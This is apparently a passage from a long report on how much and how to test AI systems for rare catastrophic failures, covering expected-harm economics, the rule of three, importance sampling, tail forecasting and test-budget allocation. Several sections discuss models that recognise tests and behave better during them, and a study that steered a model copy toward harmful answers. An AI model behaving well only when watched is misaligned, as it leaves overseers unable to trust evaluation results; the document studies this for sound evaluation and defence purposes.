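Shulman and Thornley can multiply probabilities by losses because they limit the loss, with each death costing a fixed sum. Without a limit, the expected harm may be infinite. Suppose a $1 billion loss has a chance of 1 in 1,000, a $10 billion loss 1 in 10,000, a $100 billion loss 1 in 100,000, and so on without end. Each step adds $1 million to the expected harm, so the total is infinite. If the chance fell a hundredfold at each step instead, the additions would shrink to $100,000, then $10,000, and so on, and the total would be about $1.1 million. Both examples have fat tails, meaning that the probability of extreme losses falls more slowly than exponentially, but only the first makes the expected harm infinite.

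Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that not knowing how widely outcomes vary is enough to create fat tails. Suppose future living standards follow a bell curve of unknown width. Economists who estimate the width from past observations have to allow for the chance that it is much wider than it looks. The resulting distribution, Student's t, looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has fat tails. More observations make the tails thinner, but no finite number makes them as thin as a bell curve's.

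Weitzman then asked how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future. The worse off people are in the future, the more that unit is worth to them. Let z be the fall in the logarithm of consumption, so that each increase of 1 in z divides consumption by about 2.7. Two things happen as z grows:

- the value of an extra unit rises in proportion to exp(ηz), where η measures risk aversion
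- the probability falls only in proportion to 1/z^(n+k), where n is the number of observations and k is the strength of prior knowledge

An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the product increases without limit and the sacrifice people should make today has no finite value. This is Weitzman's "dismal theorem". It implies that cost-benefit analysts can't safely ignore the worst outcomes just because the evidence about them is poor, since poor evidence makes the tail fat.

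Analysts can restore a finite answer by capping the loss. Weitzman does this by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which society counts as dead. He derives that minimum from something like a value of statistical life for the whole of civilisation. If that value is 100 times a year's consumption per person, and η is 2, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption. If it is 1,000 times, the minimum is about 0.1%. The answer can then depend heavily on a value that nobody knows. The theorem also applies only to losses that could spread to everything a society has, which excludes the grid operator's $2 billion blackout.

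William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the necessary conditions are limited, and developed the criticism in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). One condition is that the harm from losing consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus points out that a society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of an impact, even at odds of 1 in 10 to the power of a million. Real societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when removing them costs too much. (Whether they are right to do so is a separate question about very small probabilities.)

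The theorem also applies only if the tail is fat enough. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is finite as long as risk aversion is less than 1 plus the tail exponent, which is lower for fatter tails. Nordhaus estimated the exponent from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and most estimates were between about 2.3 and 4.5. With an exponent of 3, the theorem would apply only if risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

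Nordhaus's remaining objection, that the theorem does not cover what any policy achieves, matters most for a testing budget. If no policy could prevent the very worst asteroid strikes, those strikes would not affect the choice of policy, however much they added to expected harm. The same goes for AI disasters that no evaluation could help to prevent.

Weitzman answered the first version of this criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). Weitzman wrote that the central ideas don't depend on the particular mathematics, and that Nordhaus's own climate models use the same kind of preferences that Nordhaus called unrealistic. Changing how those models treat very high temperatures can drastically change the resulting policy advice.

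Nordhaus has the stronger argument about infinity, since a cap on losses is reasonable and the theorem fails once there is one. But Weitzman is right that the choice of cap can then determine the answer. We can't use Nordhaus's data to set the cap for AI, because all 188 countries survived their slumps and could trade with others that were doing better. Nordhaus also lists "robotic enslavement" among the tail events that might deserve attention.

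Jones, like Shulman and Thornley, in effect sets the cap at the sum of the individual lives lost. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, uses asteroid defence to test whether governments behave as if they valued extinction this way. By Chevalier's rough estimate, the United States spent at most $3 billion on a programme that halved the risk of a devastating impact, lowering each American's chance of death over ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark that Chevalier takes from Jones. People may care less about extinction than the sum suggests. But voters may also find small probabilities hard to judge, or each country may hope another will pay, so low past spending is weak evidence about how much a country ought to spend.

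### From reducing risk to testing for it

These calculations all cover more than evaluation. Jones's "mitigation" includes anything that lowers the risk, which could mean research, security and restrictions on use as well as testing. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari (2025) asks what the investment would consist of and observes that most proposed measures also affect AI development.

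Even so, the value of a statistical life can show how effective an evaluation programme would have to be. Suppose the United States spent $10 billion on evaluation over a decade, or about $30 per person. If each life is valued at $10 million, the programme would break even if it lowered each person's risk of death by 3 in a million. If the risk from AI is 1%, the programme would need to remove about 1/3,300 of it. A programme with a 3% chance of detecting the danger, and a 1% chance that someone then averts it, would roughly break even.

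The programme seems likely to pass this test, but so would almost any measure with a slight chance of working, so passing doesn't show that evaluation is the best use of the money. The test also covers the $10 billion as a whole rather than the value of each additional dollar, so the programme could pass even if most of the money were wasted.

The result also depends heavily on guesses about how much risk evaluation would remove. An analyst who assumes 1/300 of the risk instead of 1/3,000 can justify ten times the budget, and no existing data could show which figure is right. Both could be far too high if models behave well only when they recognise a test, or if developers release their systems whatever the tests show. Testers can partly calculate in advance how likely they are to detect a failure, based on the number of tests they run and how often the failure would appear in them, but whether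 developers act on bad results depends on commercial pressure and regulation.

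## How many tests does it take to show that a failure is rare?

The best result testers can hope for is a long run of tests without a failure. Such a run can show that the failure is rare, but not that it never happens. The number of tests limits how rare testers can claim it to be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a failure has probability q per use, and each test is an independent use of the system. One test passes with probability 1 − q, so n tests all pass with probability

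(1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 1 in 100, the chance that 300 tests all pass is about 5%. A tester who has run 300 clean tests can therefore rule out failure rates above 1 in 100 with 95% confidence. For small q, (1 − q)ⁿ is very close to exp(−nq), which falls to 0.05 when nq reaches 3. At 95% confidence, then, n clean tests support only the claim that

q < 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Claim | Clean tests needed |
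|---|---|
| Fails in fewer than 1 in 100 uses | 300 |
| Fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses | 30,000 |
| Fails in fewer than 1 in a million uses | 3 million |
| Fails less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years |

Even a perfect score on Chehade and Zhu's 200 grid scenarios would have supported only a claim that the model fails less than 1.5% of the time.

The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound, because that also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand. Showing the same bound with higher confidence takes more tests. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), a study of models answering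 simple maths problems, gives an upper bound of 5.3 in a million for models that made no errors on a million questions, which is what the formula gives at 99.5% confidence.

If one of the n tests fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n. If engineers then repair the fault, the earlier tests were run on a different system, and the repair may have introduced a new fault.

The cost of running 3 million tests depends heavily on the task. Three million short questions would cost about $1,000 at the price per call in *The Paradox of Robustness*, but the total would be about $270 million at the $89.90 per task that *Beyond Final Scores* reported for the most expensive agent. Even with a failure rate of one in a million, a popular model that answers a million queries a day would fail about once a day.

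The same arithmetic explains k, which measures how hard a fault is to find in the grid model's budget calculation. If each test has a chance q of revealing the fault, the chance that n tests reveal it is about 1 − exp(−nq), so k is the cost of 1/q tests. If one test in a million reveals the fault, a k of $0.5 million means each test costs 50 cents. At $5 a test, k would be $5 million, well above the $1.8 million at which looking for the fault stops being worthwhile.

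### Why software engineers can't rely on testing alone

Engineers met this problem when computers began to control aircraft and industrial plants. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. At that limit, the system would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Waiting for one failure would take about 1.14 million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli note that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

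Repairing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. Reliability growth models use the times between past failures to predict a program's reliability after the latest repair. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program whose failure rate fell about fourfold with each repair. On that trend, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear.

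Some AI systems would need fewer tests than flight controls, because Butler and Finelli's target limits the risk of each mission and these systems receive fewer inputs per mission. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that handles ten inputs a second needs the 1.14 million years of testing, but one that handles a single input an hour needs 32 years, which could be split among many computers. A model that advises a control room a few times a day is much closer to the hourly system. But it would still need billions of tests, and a person or a program would have to check every answer.

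Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion from a different direction. They asked what an observer who starts with no opinion about a program should expect after t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for a further t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program therefore has a 50:50 chance of running for another 1,000 without one. To have the same chance of running for a billion more hours without a failure, it must first run for a billion hours without one.

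They also found that debugging improves reliability less and less as it goes on. In test data from a command and control system, the average time between failures rose 3.7-fold while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Testers find the frequent faults first, so the remaining ones take longer to appear and fixing them helps less. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study of IBM software in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of them would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that appears every five years would prevent ten times as many. The number of bugs fixed is therefore a poor measure of safety.

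### What prior evidence can add

Before testing a system, engineers know how it was built, how similar systems have performed and what its safeguards can do. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few experts could justify that much detail.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is smaller than" one in a thousand. The method then considers every complete set of beliefs that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

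Suppose an operator wants to be 95% confident that q is below 1 in a million, and already has good grounds to be 80% confident that it is below 1 in 10 million. The most pessimistic view that fits those grounds is an 80% chance that q is exactly 1 in 10 million and a 20% chance that it is just above 1 in a million. After n clean tests, the operator's confidence in the claim is

0.8(1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ / [0.8(1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ + 0.2(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ]

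This reaches 95% after about 1.7 million tests. Other starting points give very different totals.

| Prior confidence that q is below 1 in 10 million | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 0.8 million |
| 95% | None |

The method needs fewer tests only because the operator already believes that the failure rate, q, is probably below a limit ten times lower than the one they want to establish. If they were 80% confident only that q is below 1 in a million, no number of clean tests would raise that confidence in the worst case, because tests can't distinguish a q just below the limit from one just above it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is right that the method could reduce test mileage for self-driving vehicles to a feasible level, but only for an assessor who is already fairly confident.

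Such confidence is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded on all n earlier projects. An observer with no other information should give the next project a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success. After ten successes, that leaves a 1 in 12 chance of failure, which is far too high to support a claim of one in a million. Mathematical proofs can justify more confidence, but they apply to a description of the system and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining several kinds of evidence helps, though not dramatically.

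An operator can also gather evidence during use. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a limited release keeps the risk small and each safe period justifies a wider release. The grid operator might use its model on a few lines for a year before extending it to the rest. This provides evidence from real conditions but carries a small chance of damage.

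### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Plain testing wastes nearly every test on an ordinary success, so several research groups have looked for ways to make failures more common during testing and then correct the estimated failure rate for the increase. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied it to harmful answers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request a thousand times and give a harmful answer the next time. They measured the average difference in the model's internal activity between safe and unsafe examples, then added that difference to the activity of a copy of the model, which made the copy give harmful answers far more often. To keep the copy close to the original, they blended the two models' word probabilities or switched to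 the original after the copy's first few words. They used a tenth of the requests to find the best settings.

For each answer i from the copy, let hᵢ be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Let Pᵢ be the probability that the original model would give that answer, and Uᵢ the probability that the copy would. With N answers,

estimated failure probability = (1/N) × Σ hᵢPᵢ/Uᵢ

If 100 of 500 answers from the copy are harmful, and the copy was 2,000 times more likely than the original to give each of them, the original's estimated rate of harmful answers is 1 in 10,000. At that rate, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers in 500 from the original.

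The experiments covered 313 harmful requests and five fairly small models. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Importance sampling produced estimates that generally agreed with the results from those 10,000 answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

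A twentyfold reduction would cut 3 million tests to 150,000, but 3 billion only to 150 million. The advantage over plain sampling was larger for rarer behaviour, so the reduction might be greater for failures rarer than those studied. Nobody can easily confirm that, because it would require plain sampling, which is impractical for failures that rare.

The method has other limits, some of which Angell and colleagues point out. It requires access to the model's weights (the numbers that define it), and outside testers often lack that access. It also depends on the copy failing in the same ways as the original. If the original fails in a way that the added push doesn't make more likely, the copy will rarely fail that way, and the estimate will probably be too low.

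The result also applies to only one exact wording of a request, so it is a poor guide to the risk across all the ways people might phrase it. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase the requests without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand.

Testers without access to a model's weights can work toward a rare failure in stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to answers that run far too long. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the longest answers, generates variations on them, and repeats. If one prompt in ten passes each stage, one in a million passes six stages. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations, including on two leading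 commercial models.

The method works only when a failure has degrees. A plan that loads a line to 95% of its limit is a near miss, but a fault triggered by a single odd phrase may have no near misses. Eshra and colleagues also build their prompts from random points in another model's map of word meanings, and they warn that their results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

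### Extrapolating from the worst queries

A forecaster can also study near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, give each test query an elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. As a system receives more queries, the highest probability among them rises in a fairly regular way.

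Write Q(n) for the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for many kinds of data

−log(−log Q(n)) = A + B log n

where A and B are constants. Plotted against log n, this is a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten worst queries in a test and extend it. With 1,000 test queries they can measure the worst 1% and the worst 0.1%, and from these they predict the worst 0.001%, which a system would meet about once in 100,000 queries.

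They tried this on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 test queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their test sizes, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the queries. Low forecasts are the dangerous ones because they make a system look safer than it is.

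A margin of error of a factor of ten is wide, but it's better than knowing nothing about queries that nobody has tried. The assumption that the line stays straight is doubtful. Jones and colleagues checked it over at most a factor of a thousand, and a real deployment may be millions of times larger than a test. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, whereas real users change their habits and attackers adapt to the model. The ten worst test queries can't reveal a fault that appears only under conditions unlike any in the test.

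### Estimating from the model's internals

These methods all need the dangerous behaviour to appear, if only as a small probability. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, wants to estimate how likely failure is without having to find any input that causes it. One reason is that a model might deliberately behave well whenever it suspects a test, and slip up so rarely that no search would catch it.

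Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives a toy example. Suppose a detector flags an action as catastrophic only if 20 internal quantities are too large at once. If each is too large 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small for any amount of testing to measure.

For a real network, the researchers propose to work through the layers in order. They describe the possible inputs as a probability distribution, estimate the resulting distribution of activity in the first layer, use that to estimate the distribution in the second, and continue to the output. The simplest version treats the activity in each layer as a multidimensional bell curve and tracks only the neurons' average activity and how their activity varies together.

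In the toy example, the estimate would be far too low if the same unusual input made all 20 quantities too large. The chance of a catastrophe would then be 1%, not 10⁻⁴⁰. A bell curve is also a poor guide to extremes, which the method is meant to estimate. The Alignment Research Center said that its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling in experiments.

Later work has made progress on small networks. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested ways to estimate how often a model would choose one particular word fragment, with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Their models had one to four layers, far fewer than a commercial model has. Methods that searched for inputs that trigger this choice often found none and estimated zero. An earlier method that used the model's internal activity avoided zeros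 but tended to overestimate, because it treated parts of that activity as independent when they weren't. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which approaches the event in stages inside the network, was less biased and often did better when they penalised high and low errors equally.

When they penalised underestimates more heavily, the older method could do better. A safety evaluator might reasonably prefer it, since an overestimate wastes money but an underestimate may lead to deaths. None of this work has yet measured catastrophic behaviour in a large model, though. A model's choice of a particular word fragment is easy to define, but nobody has a comparably exact detector for "a switching plan that will black out the region".

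### When clean tests count for less

The rule of three assumes that tests resemble real use, that they are independent, that somebody notices every failure, and that the system stays the same. All four assumptions are doubtful for language models.

Real use is hard to copy in a test because a model's accuracy can vary widely with the kind of question and the format of the prompt. Zhao cites a model that scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another, and a separate study in which changing only the prompt format moved a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

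Developers can narrow this gap with records of real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations that users had held with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst was off by a factor of 21, mainly because the simulated environment didn't match the real one. The method can still miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

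Tests also overlap. A grid operator that tests 3,000 weather scenarios, each worded 1,000 different ways, runs 3 million tests. But if the fault depends only on the weather, the operator learns no more than it would from 3,000 tests.

Evaluators usually have another AI model judge the answers, and these judges make mistakes. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) compared an automated judge with a human on 200 answers and found that the judge caught 76% of the failures. False alarms are just as much of a problem when failures are rare. A judge that wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 would raise 3,000 alarms in 3 million clean tests, and people would have to check them all.

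A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of the traditional tests in each category as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. These results don't prove that a model will change its behaviour when it recognises a test, but in the worst case, only the tests it mistakes for real use are evidence that a failure is rare.

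These problems can cut the value of 3 million clean tests sharply.

| Problem | Tests that count | Failure rate the tests can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 million | Above 1 in a million |
| The judge misses 24% of failures | 2.3 million | Above 1.3 in a million |
| The model behaves well in the 99% of tests it recognises | 30,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| The tests reword 3,000 scenarios, and the fault depends only on the scenario | 3,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 |

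Updates can also make all the earlier evidence out of date at once. Zhao defines the tested system as the model together with its instructions, the documents it can look up and the filters around it. A change to any of these may alter the system's behaviour. An assessor can carry some evidence over to the new version only by assuming that the change did no harm, which is part of what the tests were meant to show.

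### How much of the claim testing can carry

The AI system with a yearly disaster probability of about 1 in 10,000 had about a one in a billion chance of causing a disaster on each use. An operator relying on testing alone would need 3 billion tests without a disaster to show that the chance is this low.

But the one-in-a-billion figure was the product of a fault probability of 1 in 10, a per-use probability of 1 in a million, and a 1 in 100 chance that the safeguards miss a dangerous output. Three million clean tests of the model could support the per-use probability. Support for the other two probabilities, which together contribute a factor of a thousand, would have to come from elsewhere.

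If the model recognises 99% of its tests, the same effort might support only four of the nine. If the per-use probability is 1 in 10,000 and the other numbers stay the same, the yearly probability of disaster rises to about 1 in 100. The model could have passed every test in both cases, so the operator wouldn't know which figure was right.

Testing the safeguards is a cheaper way to make up some of the difference. To show that an interlock misses fewer than 1 in 100 dangerous instructions, engineers can give it 300 dangerous instructions and check that it blocks every one. Lowering the bound on the model's own failure rate by the same factor of 100 would take 297 million more tests without a failure. The comparison holds only if the interlock doesn't tend to fail in the same situations as the model. Littlewood and Strigini reported that programs written by separate teams fail together more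 often than chance would predict, partly because some inputs are difficult for every team. An interlock that calculates the load on each line is therefore a better safeguard for a language model than a second language model would be.

The remaining factor of ten comes from the judgement that the fault has only a 1 in 10 chance of existing. Tests that find no failures can lower that chance if the fault would occur often enough for them to detect it. They can't lower it much for a fault that occurs once in a billion uses, so the operator's figure for such a fault will be nearly the same after 3 million tests as before.

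## How should a fixed testing budget be divided?

A grid operator that can afford 30,000 tests could run 30,000 different scenarios once each, or 200 scenarios 150 times each. The operator can divide its budget among risks using the rule that the last dollar spent on each should prevent the same amount of harm. It still has to decide how many scenarios to cover, how often to repeat each one, and how long to let the model work on it.

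### Many cases or many repeats

Repeating a test matters because a language model can pass it once and fail it later. If a prompt makes a model misbehave 1% of the time, five tries have about a 5% chance of revealing the problem, and 150 tries have a 78% chance.

Broadwater and Broadwater measured the difference on 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark based on regulations and policies. Two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, answered every prompt five times, then 150 times in a separate run. An automated judge marked each answer as safe or unsafe.

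| | Qwen, 5 answers each | Qwen, 150 answers each | Gemma, 5 answers each | Gemma, 150 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that were unsafe | 7.50% | 7.54% | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one unsafe answer | 771 | 1,554 | 84 | 290 |

Another 854,100 answers per model barely changed the estimated overall rate, because five answers to each prompt had already provided a sample of more than 28,000. But the extra answers doubled the number of prompts known to trigger unsafe answers from Qwen and more than tripled it for Gemma.

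An operator who wants to know the average failure rate should test many cases a few times each. Someone worried about a severe failure needs to know which situations can trigger it, so that engineers can repair the model or keep it out of those situations. Finding them requires testing each case many times. Averages are also a poor guide when an attacker can choose the prompt. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent 100 harmful requests to an older OpenAI model that refused most of them almost every time. They put a 90% probability on there being at least one request that the model refused less than 2% of the time. An attacker who found such a request would get a harmful answer on nearly every attempt.

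Testing each case once can also make a system look more dependable than it is. In the same study, an agent answered 17 of 27 web-research questions correctly in a single run. After repeated runs, the best estimate was that it could answer only six of them correctly more than 90% of the time.

Repeating some tasks is useful even to an evaluator who wants only an average score, because it shows how far to trust that average. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, give the example of 880 coding tasks run once each, where the score may be exactly right but the evaluator can't tell whether a second run would give the same results. With a budget of 1,100 runs, they ran every task once and a random 220 a second time. In 15 of 16 model configurations, the margin of error was narrower than for 1,100 runs picked at random, typically by about 31%.

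### Choosing which clean cases to test again

Few evaluators have the budget for 150 answers to every prompt. Qwen gave no unsafe answer to 4,923 prompts in the first round, but it gave at least one to 790 of them (16%) in the longer run. Broadwater and Broadwater call these hidden failures, and they looked for a way to find them with fewer tests.

They trained a statistical model on the first-round results to predict how likely a prompt was to cause a failure, based on its wording and meaning. They then used these predictions to rank the prompts that had not yet caused a failure. To keep the comparison fair, they scored each prompt with a version of the model that had not been trained on that prompt or on others with the same intent.

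The riskiest 10% contained 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's, while a random 10% would contain about 10%. For Qwen, finding 201 hidden failures took 74,000 answers, or about 370 per failure, compared with about 930 if the selection had been random.

Ranking prompts by how closely they resembled known failures was much simpler than using the statistical model and worked nearly as well. It found 2.4 times as many of Qwen's hidden failures as chance, compared with 2.5 times for the statistical model. For Gemma, the figures were 1.7 and 1.9. A team without a statistician could therefore get most of the benefit by looking for prompts similar to those that had already failed.

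About three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top 10%, so a low ranking doesn't prove that a prompt is safe. Both models are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The automated judge and the human who checked it agreed on 80% of answers, and the human considered about a fifth of the judge's flagged answers safe. A single wrong flag among 150 answers is enough to count a prompt as a failure, so some of the hidden failures may not be real.

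For very rare failures, the greater difficulty is that the ranking learns from failures in the first round. It worked less well for Gemma, which had failed on 84 prompts, than for Qwen, which had failed on 771. In one condition on a smaller benchmark, the ranking found one of only two hidden failures, which could easily have been luck. If the first round finds no failures, the method has nothing to learn from, and the grid operator would have to choose cases by engineering judgement, perhaps starting with plans that loaded a line close to its limit.

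### Putting tests where results vary most

Evaluators can also give some kinds of case more tests from the start. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, gave the name active testing to choosing test cases deliberately so that a smaller number gives an accurate estimate. One way to choose them is Neyman allocation, a rule from survey statistics. It divides the cases into groups and sets the number of tests for each group in proportion to the group's size multiplied by the spread of its results:

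tests for group h = n × W_h σ_h / (W₁σ₁ + W₂σ₂ + …)

Here n is the total number of tests, W is a group's share of real use, and σ is the standard deviation of its results. If each test is pass or fail and the model fails with probability p, σ is √(p(1 − p)). This is largest when the model fails half the time, and zero when it always passes or always fails, in which case a single test gives the correct failure rate.

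Suppose the grid operator can run 1,000 tests, and the model proposes a bad plan 1% of the time on ordinary days and 10% of the time in storms.

| | Share of use | Failure probability | Spread (σ) | Tests if divided by share of use | Tests under Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary days | 90% | 1% | 0.10 | 900 | 750 |
| Storms | 10% | 10% | 0.30 | 100 | 250 |

An operator who divided the tests by share of use would need about 1,250 of them to estimate the overall failure rate as precisely.

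Dividing total failures by total tests would overstate the failure rate, though. The 750 ordinary tests should produce about 7.5 failures and the 250 storm tests about 25, which is 3.3% of all tests, while the true rate is 1.9%. The figure is too high because storms make up a quarter of the tests, more than their share of use. Kossen and colleagues point out that active testing always introduces this kind of bias and show how to remove it. Here, the operator multiplies each group's failure rate by its share of use and adds the results, a correction similar to the one in importance sampling.

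The table weights all failures equally. If a bad plan in a storm does ten times as much damage as one on an ordinary day, the operator should calculate σ from the losses instead. This multiplies σ for storms by ten, and storms then get about 770 of the 1,000 tests.

The formula requires the spread, which nobody knows before testing. Liu, Liu and colleagues estimated it with a cheaper model in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026). They had that model answer each question ten times and assumed that the model under test would be less reliable on questions where the cheaper model's answers varied more. The method needed 15% to 28% fewer expert-marked answers than random sampling (22.9% fewer on average). They tried it only on questions with a definite right answer, and it depends on the same questions being difficult for both models.

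Another approach is to run a small pilot. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, proposes testing every question a few times, calculating the spread, and using the formula to allocate the remaining tests. But a pilot can miss rare failures and so misallocate those tests. If the grid model fails in one storm out of 1,000, a pilot with 50 storms has a 95% chance of showing no failures. The estimated spread is then zero, and the formula gives storms no further tests.

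Liu and colleagues prevent this by adding a constant to each group's estimated spread, so that no group drops out. The operator could also use the rule of three, by which fifty tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%, and put that figure into the formula until further tests lower it.

Kher and colleagues avoid a separate pilot by updating their estimates after every run. They give the next run to the prompt they expect will most reduce uncertainty about how many prompts meet a chosen reliability standard. On two sets of agent tasks, this method took 43% to 44% fewer runs than working through the prompts in rotation.

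With the 100 harmful requests, the method saved no runs when the standard was a 95% refusal rate. The model refused nearly all of the requests nearly every time, and confirming that a request meets such a high standard takes many runs whatever the order. At standards of 80% or lower, the method saved more than half of the runs. Evaluators of severe failures care about standards far above 95%, so the method would probably save them little or nothing.

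### How long to let each test run

When the system under test is an agent, the evaluator also has to decide how much computation to allow per attempt, usually measured in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. A cap limits the cost of each attempt, but an agent that reaches it may fail a task it could have finished.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave models tasks that involve breaking into computer systems. Attackers could use the same abilities against critical infrastructure, such as a power company. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks were solved only when models had a budget of at least 10 million tokens. No model with less than 30 million tokens completed a longer exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

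The cap also changes estimates of a model's time horizon, defined here as the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for the most capable models from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the higher cap than older ones, so the low cap understated the progress between them. For models released over the past year, the upward trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher cap.

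Each of these long runs is not especially expensive. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, gives an average cost of about $10 per run at the 50-million-token cap and a maximum below $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. But each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size costs twice as much as the one before. AISI has since said that some evaluations of the most advanced models need hundreds of millions of tokens.

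An evaluator can also divide a fixed number of tokens between several shorter attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many subjects, using ten short attempts raised the chance of at least one correct answer from 42% to 61%. On the hard mathematics problems of FrontierMath, it raised that chance only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newer models did worse. Splitting the budget helps only if each attempt is still long enough to make progress on the problem.

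### Minimum informative budgets

AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking at what point extra compute stops helping a model solve harder tasks. An agent that fails below that point may only have run out of tokens, so a failure above it is better evidence that the model can't do the task, at least with the tools and instructions it had.

Evaluators can raise the token cap and check whether the score is still rising. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the cap with the score at half the cap. They describe growth as weak if the score rises by less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points for the last doubling. By this standard, all ten models they examined on AISI's narrow cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. A 14-hour time horizon may therefore be an underestimate too.

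A flat curve can also mislead. If a time or step limit ends each run early, the score will stop rising no matter how many tokens the agent has left.

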